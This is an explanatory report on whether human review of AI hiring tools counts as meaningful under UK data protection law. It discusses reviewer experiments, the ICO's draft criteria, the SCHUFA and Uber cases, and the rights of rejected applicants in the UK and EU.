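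Still, these were professionals doing their normal work, and they did not just accept what the software gave them. Unlike the ICO manager, though, they look for people to contact and can search beyond the list, so they can find someone the tool overlooked. A manager who reads down from the greens until she has filled her interview slots has no step for finding such people.

### What has made review better?

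Researchers have proposed many more ways to improve human review than they have tested in these studies, and the test results are only modestly encouraging.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before they looked at the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with words or pictures of high and low status. People who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. Employers sometimes use similar tests in training on unconscious bias, and the University of Washington's announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), suggests that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in their training for hiring.

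The overall effect of taking the test first was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was. The effect also depended on the status of the job, not on what the tool had recommended, so the test may have made people less inclined to stereotype in general without making them any better at resisting the tool's recommendations. The researchers did not check whether the effect would last beyond a 25-minute session.

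Telling people about a tool's faults hasn't obviously helped. The professionals with the generic tool knew that it took account of gender and nationality, and they followed it as readily as others followed the fair tool. But they had all received the warning, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved without it. Dell'Acqua's experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing a tool's error rate either, because every recruiter with a tool knew how accurate it was. Recruiters did rely more on the more accurate tools, but those with the 85% tool still overruled it too often.

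The professionals also saw how each characteristic had affected the tool's grade, and again no comparison group saw only the grade. Earlier research that Wilson and colleagues review suggests that such explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance on AI, depending on their type, and are more useful for difficult tasks.

Experienced reviewers could help, but apparently only with a poor tool. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% tool because they were more willing to think for themselves. For the same reason, they did worse with the 85% tool and the perfect one. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people with hiring experience resisted the biased recommendations any better, though probably few of their participants were professional recruiters.

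Deliberately using a weaker tool, as Dell'Acqua's results might suggest, seems unwise. On Collins's figures, the employer would give up ten points of accuracy in the software to gain one point in the final decisions, and even that gain may be noise. Dell'Acqua himself prefers tools designed to keep reviewers engaged and thinks stronger incentives might also help, but he tested neither.

Practice might improve review. In the 27-month study at Jobindex, the ratio rose over time for candidates whom recruiters contacted after using the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the tool's strengths and weaknesses. But the tool's recommendations for those jobs also became more balanced, although nobody had retrained it. A change in who was in the database could explain both changes.

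A manager might catch more of the system's mistakes if she read the application before seeing the score, had more time for each one, or wrote down her reasons for every rejection. None of these three experiments compared people who worked in these ways with people who didn't. In Washington, for instance, everyone had the same four minutes, and the recommendations appeared together with the CVs. Kaya and Bogers note that Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. They think this may be why the ratios went up and down, but they didn't test it.

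### From five CVs to ten thousand applications

Laboratory studies dominate this field partly because employers rarely give researchers access to real hiring data. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study, calling such access "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive.

Some features of the experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. The Washington participants were mostly not recruiters, and they earned $8.65 whatever they chose. They had no colleagues to answer to and would never meet the people they selected. The severe bias was also far cruder than an employer would probably see in practice. The candidates were equally good by design, so participants had little reason to go against the recommendation. A manager who sees an outstanding application with a red score has a much better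 reason to overrule the score, but this experiment didn't test how often she would.

Other features of the experiment make reviewers look better. Participants saw every candidate on the screen and had to choose, whereas the ICO's managers often left low scorers unread. The Washington participants had about a minute for each qualified CV, which may well be more than a red application gets on a busy day. The researchers also excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. The published results therefore describe the more attentive decisions, but an employer's results include its managers' careless ones too.

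The sessions were also short, and nobody in these experiments read applications for a week. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked faster in the second half of the main task but were about as accurate as in the first, so tiredness did not seem to matter much within an hour.

The lack of feedback probably carries over to real screening, where managers can't tell whether they were right about the candidates they reject. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards complained that they couldn't tell whether their own decisions or the tool's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

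The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded from the experiment in Italy and Germany that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, and the evidence supports little beyond that. It doesn't prove that human review cannot work, and Wilson and colleagues explicitly don't recommend taking people out of the process. The experiments show that reviewers who see a recommendation, have little time and get no feedback correct few of its biases and also reject a fair amount of good advice. The Danish recruiters worked under better conditions and corrected part of the imbalance. Whether better conditions are worth paying for in every case depends on what else the employer could do with the money.

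An employer could test its own managers fairly simply by hiding the scores on a random sample of applications and comparing the managers' decisions with those on similar applications where the scores were visible. If managers reject many more red candidates when the scores are visible, the scores are influencing their decisions. The test wouldn't show which decisions were right, but it would be much better evidence than the rate at which managers agree with the tool, since a manager could accept 98% of the red scores after reading every application carefully or without reading any.

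## When does the law treat a human's review as nominal?

A manager who nearly always agrees with the tool is really making the decisions only if their involvement counts as meaningful. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, so UK employers mostly have to work from the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

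### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO lists five criteria for meaningful involvement but says the list is not exhaustive, so an employer that meets all five has a good case but no guarantee that its review will count as meaningful.

The first criterion is timing. A person has to review the decision before the organisation applies it, while she can still change it. A recruiter who reviews rejections after the emails have gone out is too late, however carefully she reads them. In an example from the ICO, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as automated.

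The reviewer must also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The ICO lists these as two criteria without explaining how they differ. Plausibly, influence is practical and authority is formal. A recruiter may be authorised to override a red score but have no influence because the green candidates filled the interview slots before she started. A junior colleague may influence results by leaving comments for someone else but have no authority to change them. The word "discretion" suggests that the reviewer must also be free to use her own judgement, so an employer that allowed overrides only for technical faults would probably not meet the second criterion.

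The ICO expects a competent reviewer to have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A reviewer with twenty years in recruitment won't know from that experience how a bought-in tool turned an applicant's answers into a score of 38, or which applicants it tends to score wrongly. The employer can't teach her this unless the vendor explains it.

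Finally, the reviewer must take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. If a tool scores written answers, the reviewer presumably has to read them. If it scores a game, the data may be several hundred clicks and reaction times, which no recruiter can sensibly weigh. The ICO acknowledges more generally that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the results of profiling because it is often complex. For some tools, then, an employer may be unable to provide genuine review unless the reviewer has other material, such as a CV, and is free to prefer it to the score.

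In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is a fairly easy case because anyone can check a list of arrival times, and the manager may know of a reason for the lateness, such as a broken-down train. A manager reviewing a personality score would have much less to check.

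### Why spot checks don't count

The ICO says the reviewer should apply these criteria every time she makes a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that go unchecked have no meaningful human involvement. The same reasoning rules out a properly designed random sample. If an employer carefully reviews a random 5% of 9,900 rejections, nobody has considered the other 9,405 applicants.

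This follows naturally from the Act's test, which is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking "the decision", in the singular. The result can still be odd, because reading 495 files properly would probably teach an employer more about its tool's mistakes than glancing at all 9,900. But what the employer learned would help later applicants, and would help the current ones only if it reopened their cases. Spot checks test the tool, and an employer that automates openly has good reason to use them.

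Designing the system, choosing the weights in a fit score, and typing in the data it processes don't count as human review either.

A cut-off is harder to classify when a manager chooses it after the applications arrive. Suppose she sees that 600 of 1,000 candidates scored below 40 and tells the system to reject them all. She acted at the right time, with full authority, and her choice determined the outcome, so she did much more than a designer does. But she looked only at the distribution of scores and didn't consider any of the 600 people individually, so she would fail the criterion on relevant data. The ICO doesn't discuss this case, though it is probably common.

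An employer may not know which of its rejections received real attention from a reviewer. The ICO has advice on a similar problem. When organisations have to distinguish people whom a decision seriously affects from those it doesn't, it advises them to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can separate the two groups. An employer would likewise be prudent to apply the safeguards to every rejection unless it is confident it can tell which ones received real attention.

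### Is the guidance final?

The ICO had apparently not finalised its draft guidance on automated decision-making by the middle of November 2026, although it had indicated that it would finish in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions as a next step. The draft's front page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), links to a PDF of the previous version, which the ICO will withdraw once the new text is final. The draft will also feed into the statutory code that the ICO has had a duty to prepare since 12 May 2026, according to Mondaq.

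The ICO's new guidance is still a draft. Its biggest additions to the older guidance are a section on safeguards and an explanation of the new Article 22A. The core of the test for human involvement is not new. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes it as reinforcing a long-standing view, and Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the old guidance also required involvement to be active rather than token. Details such as the treatment of spot checks could still change, but the ICO is unlikely to abandon a principle it has held for years, so an employer that waits for the final version before examining its own process is taking a risk.

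### A fixed rule and an inferred trait

None of these criteria matter if the software only applied a fixed rule. The ICO gives the example of a business that accepts some payment cards and not others. The business decided which cards to accept, and the system only enforces that choice. In contrast, a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before blocking a lease is making a decision about that person.

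The right-to-work filter falls into the same category as the payment cards when the form asks applicants directly whether they have the right to work. Suppose the employer instead uses software to estimate the answer from where each applicant studied and worked. A person still set the rule in advance that applicants without the right to work don't get an interview, but the software has analysed a career history and reached a conclusion that may be false.

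This has to count as a decision. "Reject everyone who scores below 40" is also a fixed rule, and so is "reject anyone likely to resign within a year". If a simple rule at the end were enough to take a process outside the law, every fit score with a cut-off would be exempt. The distinction depends on how the system obtained the fact to which it applies the rule. The lettings example supports this reading, since the platform presumably also has some threshold for refusing people.

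One workable test, though the ICO doesn't propose it, is whether the software could be wrong about an applicant who has told the truth. An applicant who ticks the wrong box has made her own mistake, but if she describes her career accurately and the system wrongly classes her as unable to work in the UK, she needs someone who can correct the system's mistake.

Software that reads CVs is harder to classify. A program that adds up the dates on a CV to get six years of employment does something close to arithmetic, but one that decides whether three years in a charity shop count as "customer experience" is evaluating the applicant, even if it reports the result as a yes or no. Many products probably do both, and an employer may not know which of its filters evaluate applicants.

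Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* explains that the ICO may treat an inferred characteristic as special category data, the legal term for especially sensitive information, even when the inference is uncertain. The example is a system that guesses a health condition from a chatbot conversation and uses the guess to target advertising. A recruitment tool that guessed at applicants' health and applied a rule to the guess would presumably face the tighter restrictions on such data. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the ICO has also updated its special category guidance, including the part on automated decisions.

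The ICO's distinction isn't entirely clear, even for facts that nobody has to infer. In the lateness example, the system only counts late arrivals against a fixed number, yet the ICO uses it to illustrate human involvement in a decision. If the system issued the warnings without the HR manager, the payment card reasoning would suggest that the employer had made the decision in advance, although a warning is far more serious than a declined card. European regulators took a broader view in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which describe speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making, even though a speed limit is a fixed rule. UK employers that screen with strict yes-or-no rules are therefore relying on a distinction that suits them but is not yet well tested.

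### The European line

Much of the ICO's test comes from the same guidelines. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators that then included the ICO, wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the rules "by fabricating human involvement". Its example is a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This last requirement looks slightly wider than the ICO's, which refers to the data and factors behind the decision. A recruiter who reviews only the data the tool used might satisfy the UK draft more easily than the European guidelines.

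In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which concerned the German company that produced a credit score rather than the bank that used it. The bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she wanted to know how the company had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

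The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because the bank had made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

A recruitment vendor that sells fit scores is in a somewhat similar position, and so is the employer that buys them. But the Court didn't define "strongly". It looked at how far the outcome depended on the score, whereas the ICO mostly looks at what the reviewer did. The two approaches lead to the same result for a manager who rejects red candidates unread. They could lead to different results for one who reads every application carefully and still follows the score 98% of the time. The ICO would probably say that she made the decisions. Under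 SCHUFA, a court might find that the score determined the outcome, particularly if an outside company produced it and her employer couldn't explain it. The judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. The ICO's broad definition of a decision, which includes a conclusion that may influence actions, seems to leave room for a similar argument.

Authorities in other countries have continued to make similar decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring indicators and an August 2026 Berlin court decision upholding an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

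### Uber, Ola and the reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that people had made those decisions. Its software detected suspicious patterns, a specialist team in Kraków investigated them, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

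The appeal court found the human review little more than symbolic, even though two people had agreed on the decision, which sounds better than what most job applicants get. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the team members had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers to hear their side before the decision. The court didn't need proof that the employees clicked without thinking, because Uber was the party that knew what its team did and it couldn't show enough of it.

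The second of these facts is hard to apply to hiring. No one expects a recruiter to call 9,900 people before rejecting them, and a weak application probably doesn't call for a hearing the way an accusation of fraud does. The finding on qualifications is much easier to apply. An employer that can't say who its reviewers are and what they know about the tool is in roughly the same position as Uber was.

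The quality of review mattered less in the companion cases against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The lower court had found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' pay with no human involvement. The appeal court also applied the rules to the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles that the software assigned to drivers.

Uber then received a far larger penalty over decisions that, according to the regulator, no person took part in. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, published by Reuters, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and confirmed the decision on 21 August. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French regulator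 that worked with the Dutch authority on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that its policies included human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, confirms that no court has made a final decision. The appeal could well change the result. According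 to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the EU GDPR.

If the findings stand, employers can learn more from the fine about the penalty for having no reviewer than about what a reviewer has to do. The fine does show that a provisional decision can count. When software suspends a driver, the driver has already lost income by the time a person looks at the case. Screening tools have a similar effect when they hold back low-scoring applicants until a manager has finished with the rest. Nobody has formally rejected those applicants, but if the places are filled before the manager opens their files, her review can't change the outcome.

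The Dutch authority had set out its general position in a March 2025 draft. As PPC Land describes it, assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it. In *Rechtspraak's Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action, the claimant alleges that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also break the rule.

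### Three ways to handle 600 red scores

Take the invented employer whose tool marked 600 of 1,000 candidates red, and suppose it is considering three arrangements.

In the first example, the system queues all 600 rejections and sends them at midnight, except for those of any applicants a recruiter removes. The recruiter is well trained and can remove anyone, but she opens only 30 of the files.

In the second, a contractor's staff open all 600 and spend 90 seconds on each, reading a software-generated summary. They can't change a result, but they can flag a doubtful case to the hiring manager, who looks at the flags after he has settled his shortlist.

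In the third, a recruiter reads each applicant's answers and CV next to the score and writes a line of explanation before the rejection goes out. She knows how the tool works and can send anyone through to interview.

| ICO criterion | Midnight queue | Contractor's review | Recruiter reads each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Yes, for the 30 | The reading is, but the manager acts too late | Yes |
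| Influence on the outcome | Only for the 30 | Very little | Yes |
| Authority to change it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Understanding of the tool | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Attention to the relevant data | Only for the 30 | A summary only | Yes |
| Likely result | 570 solely automated decisions | 600 solely automated decisions | Human decisions |

The contractor's arrangement would do worse than the midnight queue under the ICO's test, because none of the 600 applicants had a reviewer who could change the result. The recruiter in the queue gave 30 people a real chance, assuming she read their files properly, but her failure to remove the other 570 isn't a meaningful decision about them. An employer might still prefer the contractor's arrangement because it could truthfully report that a person had opened every file.

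Even the third arrangement doesn't guarantee good decisions. The recruiter sees the score as she reads, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that it will influence her. She can consider the case, as the legal test requires, and still be wrong.

### What would count as evidence?

The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved. An employer needs more than one kind of record because different records reveal different failures.

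Someone checking logs of which files people opened would immediately find the problem with the midnight queue, but the contractor's review would look excellent. To find the problem there, they would have to check the system's permissions and trace what happened to the flagged cases. If staff flagged 40 applicants and none reached an interview, the flags probably had no effect.

Review times are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was genuine. A manager who confirms 600 rejections in 20 minutes has spent an average of two seconds on each, which is too little time to weigh an application. But if the log shows four minutes per file, she may only have left the window open while she answered emails. Some quick reviews are also proper, for example when the applicant left every answer blank. The spread of times is therefore more informative than the average, because a manager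 who reads the applications will usually take longer on some than on others.

Written reasons help show that a review was genuine if they mention something specific in the application. The same sentence pasted under 400 names is evidence against the employer. Software can now produce a different, plausible reason for every applicant, so employers should also record who wrote each reason and when.

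The most tempting measure is the override rate, the share of the tool's results that reviewers change. It depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. For red scores it works out as:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·w

Here r is the override rate, e is the share of red scores that are wrong, c is the share of wrong red scores that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct red scores that she overturns. An employer normally knows only r.

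A reviewer who did the job well can have the same override rate as one who did it badly. Suppose that r is 2%, or 12 overrides among the 600. The tool may have made 12 mistakes, and the reviewer may have found them all. It may instead have made 120 mistakes, and she may have missed 108 of them. Or she may have picked 12 files at random because her employer had told her that a few overrides would look good. In that case, if 10% of the scores were wrong, she would have rescued about one person who deserved it and put through about 11 who didn't.

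A regulator couldn't sensibly set a minimum rate at which reviewers must overturn the tool's decisions. Reviewers would meet it by overturning decisions without considering them, and an employer with an accurate tool would have to overturn good decisions to comply. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of decisions is more suspicious than a low rate, since every profiling tool makes some mistakes, but it is a reason to investigate, not a finding that the review was nominal.

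An employer could measure c directly by planting mistakes among the real applications. It might write 30 fictitious applications that several experienced recruiters agree deserve an interview, and give them red scores. A reviewer who overturns only 3 of those scores is plainly not reading the files, or not daring to disagree with the software. If she overturns 27, she is doing well, and her employer would have much stronger evidence of real review than a log of opened files. But the law applies to each decision, so if she skipped a real applicant's file, software alone rejected that applicant, however well she did on the test.

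## Where may an employer automate openly, and what does it then owe applicants?

A UK employer that can't show that a person considered every rejection may stop claiming that one did and openly let software reject applicants. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's summary of the 2026 change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Whether applicants benefit depends on how well the right of challenge works. An employer that also recruits in Paris or Los Angeles faces quite different rules there.

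### Before the software rejects anyone

The employer first needs a lawful basis, which for most private employers will realistically be legitimate interests. It must have a legitimate purpose, need to use the data this way to achieve it, and show that applicants' interests don't outweigh its own. The number of applications matters most when judging need. A company with 10,000 applicants for 100 roles can argue fairly easily that it needs software to sift them, while one with 80 applicants for a single role could just read the applications. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) puts it more simply for applicants, saying that employers can automate if they have a valid reason.

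*Automated individual decision-making*, the part of the UK GDPR that contains Articles 22A to 22D, rules out "recognised legitimate interests" as a basis for automated decisions. This basis lets an organisation skip the balancing exercise for listed purposes such as preventing crime. Few employers would want to use it for ordinary hiring.

Employers that rely on legitimate interests to process applicants' data may overlook the right to object. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, applicants can object to this use of their data, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Applicants could in principle object before the software scores them. Probably very few will, since they would have to read the privacy notice, recognise what it describes and risk annoying an employer they hope to work for.

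The employer must also complete a data protection impact assessment, a written assessment of the risks, before it processes any candidate's information. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) lists this among the ICO's expectations, along with regular bias testing and monthly bias reviews. An employer that buys the tool from a vendor still has these duties. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that they fall on the organisation that uses the output to decide about people, and that the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

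Monthly reviews are a good habit, but an employer can easily misread them. Suppose an unbiased tool lets through 10% of every group, and 30 people from a small ethnic group apply each month. On average three will get through. But in about 18% of months, chance alone will let through one or none, and the group's success rate will be a third of everyone else's or lower. An employer that reacted to each month separately would often be reacting to chance, while one that dismissed every low month as chance could miss a real bias for years. Adding the months together as they come in avoids both mistakes, provided that the vendor hasn't changed the tool in the meantime.

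### Health, ethnicity and what the software guesses

It is much harder to automate a decision openly when it uses special category data. Article 22B prohibits solely automated significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on such data unless the employer meets one of two conditions.

The employer can rely on explicit consent, but the consent must cover all the personal data behind the decision, and the ICO doubts that consent works in most recruitment. Otherwise, the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and using the data must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A supermarket filling its graduate scheme is unlikely to meet the public interest condition.

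The word "partly" could cause trouble with tools that read free text. If an applicant explains a gap in her CV by mentioning cancer treatment, and the tool scores the whole document, her illness may or may not have lowered the score. The employer has to know whether it did, which can be hard to establish with a large language model.

The employer could remove such details before scoring, or send any application that contains them to a recruiter. The second option is legally simpler because these rules don't apply when a recruiter genuinely reviews the case. But recruiters would then assess people who disclose an illness while software assessed everyone else, so the employer would need to check that the recruiters weren't harsher.

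Software can also produce sensitive data that nobody supplied, as when a tool labels an applicant as probably depressed. The stricter rule may then apply even if the label is wrong. A tool that scores fluency in a video interview may give a low score to someone with a stammer without labelling the stammer, and it is unclear whether it has then inferred anything about health. That applicant may do better under the Equality Act 2010, because a claim of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on whether the software detected her stammer.

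Bias testing needs some of the same information. An employer can't compare success rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity. UK law allows organisations to use such data to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about particular people, so the employer must keep it out of the scoring. In its 2024 audit of vendors, the ICO found that some tools guessed people's gender and ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone, when applicants could have been asked. These guesses are sensitive data, and they are a poor basis for a bias test because errors will blur the differences the employer is looking for.

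### What the rejected applicant receives

Suppose the employer has done all this, and the applicant with the red score gets her rejection on 2 March. Article 22C entitles her to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

The information an employer gives must be about the individual applicant's case. The ICO asks for an explanation of the actual outcome, including the factors that contributed to it, whether profiling was involved and whether data from another organisation played a part. A sentence about "automated tools" in a privacy notice is not enough. Slaughter and May points out that the ICO now gives the right to this information more prominence.

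An adequate rejection email might tell the applicant that software rejected her application and that nobody read it. It might add that the software scored three written answers, that she got 31 against a cut-off of 40, and that she lost most of her marks on the teamwork question because she described what the group had done and hardly mentioned her own part. It should also tell her how to challenge the decision, since the ICO wants employers to explain this when they give people the result.

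An applicant makes representations by giving her side and adding anything the employer may have missed, such as the two years she spent running a youth club, which she had listed under hobbies. This right alone doesn't guarantee that a person will reconsider the decision, which is what human intervention is for. The reviewer must look at the data the software used and what the applicant has added, and be able to change the decision. The right to contest requires a procedure for challenging or appealing against the result, though the ICO doesn't think it has to be complicated.

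She will probably use all three rights in a single message, and the ICO expects this. If she writes on 10 March, the employer must act without undue delay and by 10 April at the latest. It can take two more months, until 10 June, if her request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her so and explain why by 10 April.

### Can an employer explain a fit score?

The first safeguard works only if the employer knows why the software scored an applicant as it did. Privacy International found little or no explanation of how the two recruitment platforms it tested turned a CV into a score. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI ones left out obvious information. An employer using such a tool would struggle to give a rejected applicant reasons that were both accurate and defensible.

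The ICO's written requirements are strict. An employer must understand the rules or factors behind its decisions, and it should use a system that leaves an audit trail of the key decision points. So an employer shouldn't automate rejections with a tool it can't explain, however well the tool predicts performance. This restriction may push some employers towards simpler scoring.

It may also push them towards reasons that only sound right. A language model can write a fluent explanation of why an answer scored 31 that may not describe what produced the score. The applicant can't tell whether the explanation is accurate, and the employer may not be able to either. One check is to change the feature given as the reason and score the answer again. If she rewrites the teamwork answer to stress her own part and the score stays at 31, the explanation was wrong.

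### Who will ask for a review?

The applicant can use the other safeguards only if she knows about them, understands the reasons for her rejection well enough to doubt them, and thinks a challenge is worth her time. The ICO handles the first condition reasonably well by requiring the employer to tell her about the safeguards when it rejects her. It also wants the process to be quick, easy and adapted to people's needs.

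Employers have mixed incentives to explain automated decisions clearly. The ICO argues that clear explanations save work, because people who don't understand a decision may challenge it unnecessarily. But a clear explanation will also show some applicants that they have a good case. If the explanation is bland, they may move on instead, since someone who has applied to 40 companies that month has little reason to argue with one of them.

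Review on request corrects a·c of the software's mistaken rejections, where a is the share of wrongly rejected applicants who ask for a review and c is the share of those cases that the reviewer puts right. If 500 of the 9,900 rejections were mistakes, 5% of those 500 people asked for a review and the reviewer corrected 80% of their cases, then 25 people would ask, 20 would get a second chance and 480 would stay wrongly rejected. A reviewer who read every file and caught only a fifth of the mistakes would give 100 people a second chance.

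These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the small number of applicants who ask for review limits the safeguard more than the reviewer's skill does. Appeal rates in other high-volume systems are often low. The people who ask may also not have the best cases, since confidence, free time and good English make someone more likely to challenge a decision without making the software more likely to have been wrong.

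Successful challenges can help other applicants, though. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results, because if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may have a fault. If eight of the 25 complaints concern youth work that the tool failed to count as experience, the employer can fix the tool, and could also rescore everyone else who listed youth work and invite those who now pass. The ICO's advice on monitoring covers only resolving the fault, so applicants who didn't complain depend on the employer's goodwill to be rescored.

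### What if the job has gone?

The applicant who complained on 10 March may get a prompt and careful review and still miss the chance of a job. If the employer interviews in the last week of March and fills its places on 1 April, a reply on 10 April meets the deadline but comes too late.

The ICO partly addresses this. It says that organisations designing a process should consider how far people can reverse or reduce the effects of a decision within a certain time, and that the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome. If an employer filled every place before reviewing the challenges, the reviewer could change only the record, which looks very much like a failure to provide human intervention at all. This is an inference from the ICO's criteria. The ICO doesn't rule on this case or require employers to keep a vacancy open.

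Employers could solve most of this themselves. A graduate scheme that recruits once a year could send rejections three weeks before interviews, review challenges within ten days and keep five interview slots open until then. It could also move anyone whose challenge succeeds into the next intake. A shop that needs a cashier by Saturday can't do any of this, and the right to a review may be worth very little for such jobs.

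Reconsidering a rejection is harder when the software ranks applicants. If everyone with a score of at least 40 gets an interview, the reviewer can ask whether this applicant deserved 40. But if the software invites the top 100, the reviewer has to know how she compares with the others, and can't learn that from her file alone. A fair reconsideration would need a few applications from around the cut-off for comparison.

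Ministers could tighten the rules without a new Act. Article 22D allows them to make regulations on how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, and to list measures that don't meet the safeguard requirements. This power would easily cover a rule that an employer must decide challenges before it fills the last place.

### A second nominal review

Human intervention can fail in the same way as human involvement. If a recruiter opens the complaint, sees the score of 31, skims the answers and confirms the result, the applicant has received two decisions without anyone really considering the application.

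The ICO responds by applying its criteria for meaningful involvement to these reviews as well. Spot checks by the employer don't count here either, because the applicant herself exercises this right.

These reviews may be better than those of a manager faced with 600 red files, because the reviewer has far fewer cases and the applicant has pointed to something specific to check. The experiments on recruiters didn't test reviews prompted by a complaint, so how much this helps is unknown. But the reviewer probably works for the department that chose the tool, and reversing a decision means admitting that the tool failed in that case. Article 22C doesn't entitle the applicant to a reviewer from outside the organisation.

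An employer could check whether its reviews of challenged applications are sound by having a second recruiter judge a sample of them without seeing the score or the first reviewer's conclusion. If the two mostly agree, the reviews are probably sound. The reviews are a formality if the second recruiter would have interviewed 30% of those applicants and the first reviewer let through 3%.

### The same rejection in the EU

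Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and presents the ten best to a manager, who glances at the list and invites all ten. The firm thinks this is probably automated decision-making under both UK and EU law. An employer in London could comply by adding the four safeguards, but one in Paris would have to arrange genuine review or find an exception to the prohibition.

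Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, explain that two of the exceptions, contract and consent, come with rights much like the UK safeguards. One drawback they note of keeping a person in the decision is that nobody has a right to learn who that person was or to contact them.

The exceptions cover decisions that the applicant explicitly consents to, that the law authorises, or that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who must accept automated screening to be considered has little choice. An employer might offer a human reader to anyone who refuses, but it then needs enough readers for everyone who does. Dechert reports that some member states have passed provisions authorising automated decisions in certain circumstances, while automated recruitment remains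 much more constrained than in the UK.

That leaves the contract exception. In their 2018 guidelines, European regulators gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for an advertised job. They accepted that the employer might be unable in practice to find suitable candidates without first removing irrelevant applications by fully automated means. Automated decisions might then be necessary to draw up a shortlist, with the aim of entering into a contract with someone on it.

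This gives employers only limited support for automating. The regulators had in mind an exceptional number of applications, and the ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 roles may not be enough. They were also talking about irrelevant applications, so removing people who lack a required nursing qualification is much easier to defend on this basis than removing qualified nurses whose personality score was 38. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, and an employer can't rely on the exception if something less intrusive would work, such as asking two more screening questions, closing the advertisement earlier or hiring temporary staff to read applications.

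It is also slightly odd to call a rejection necessary for a contract that the rejected person will never get. The regulators seem to answer that the employer can't reach a contract with anyone until it has cut the number of applications. This is sensible enough, but the guidelines don't bind courts, which might take a stricter view.

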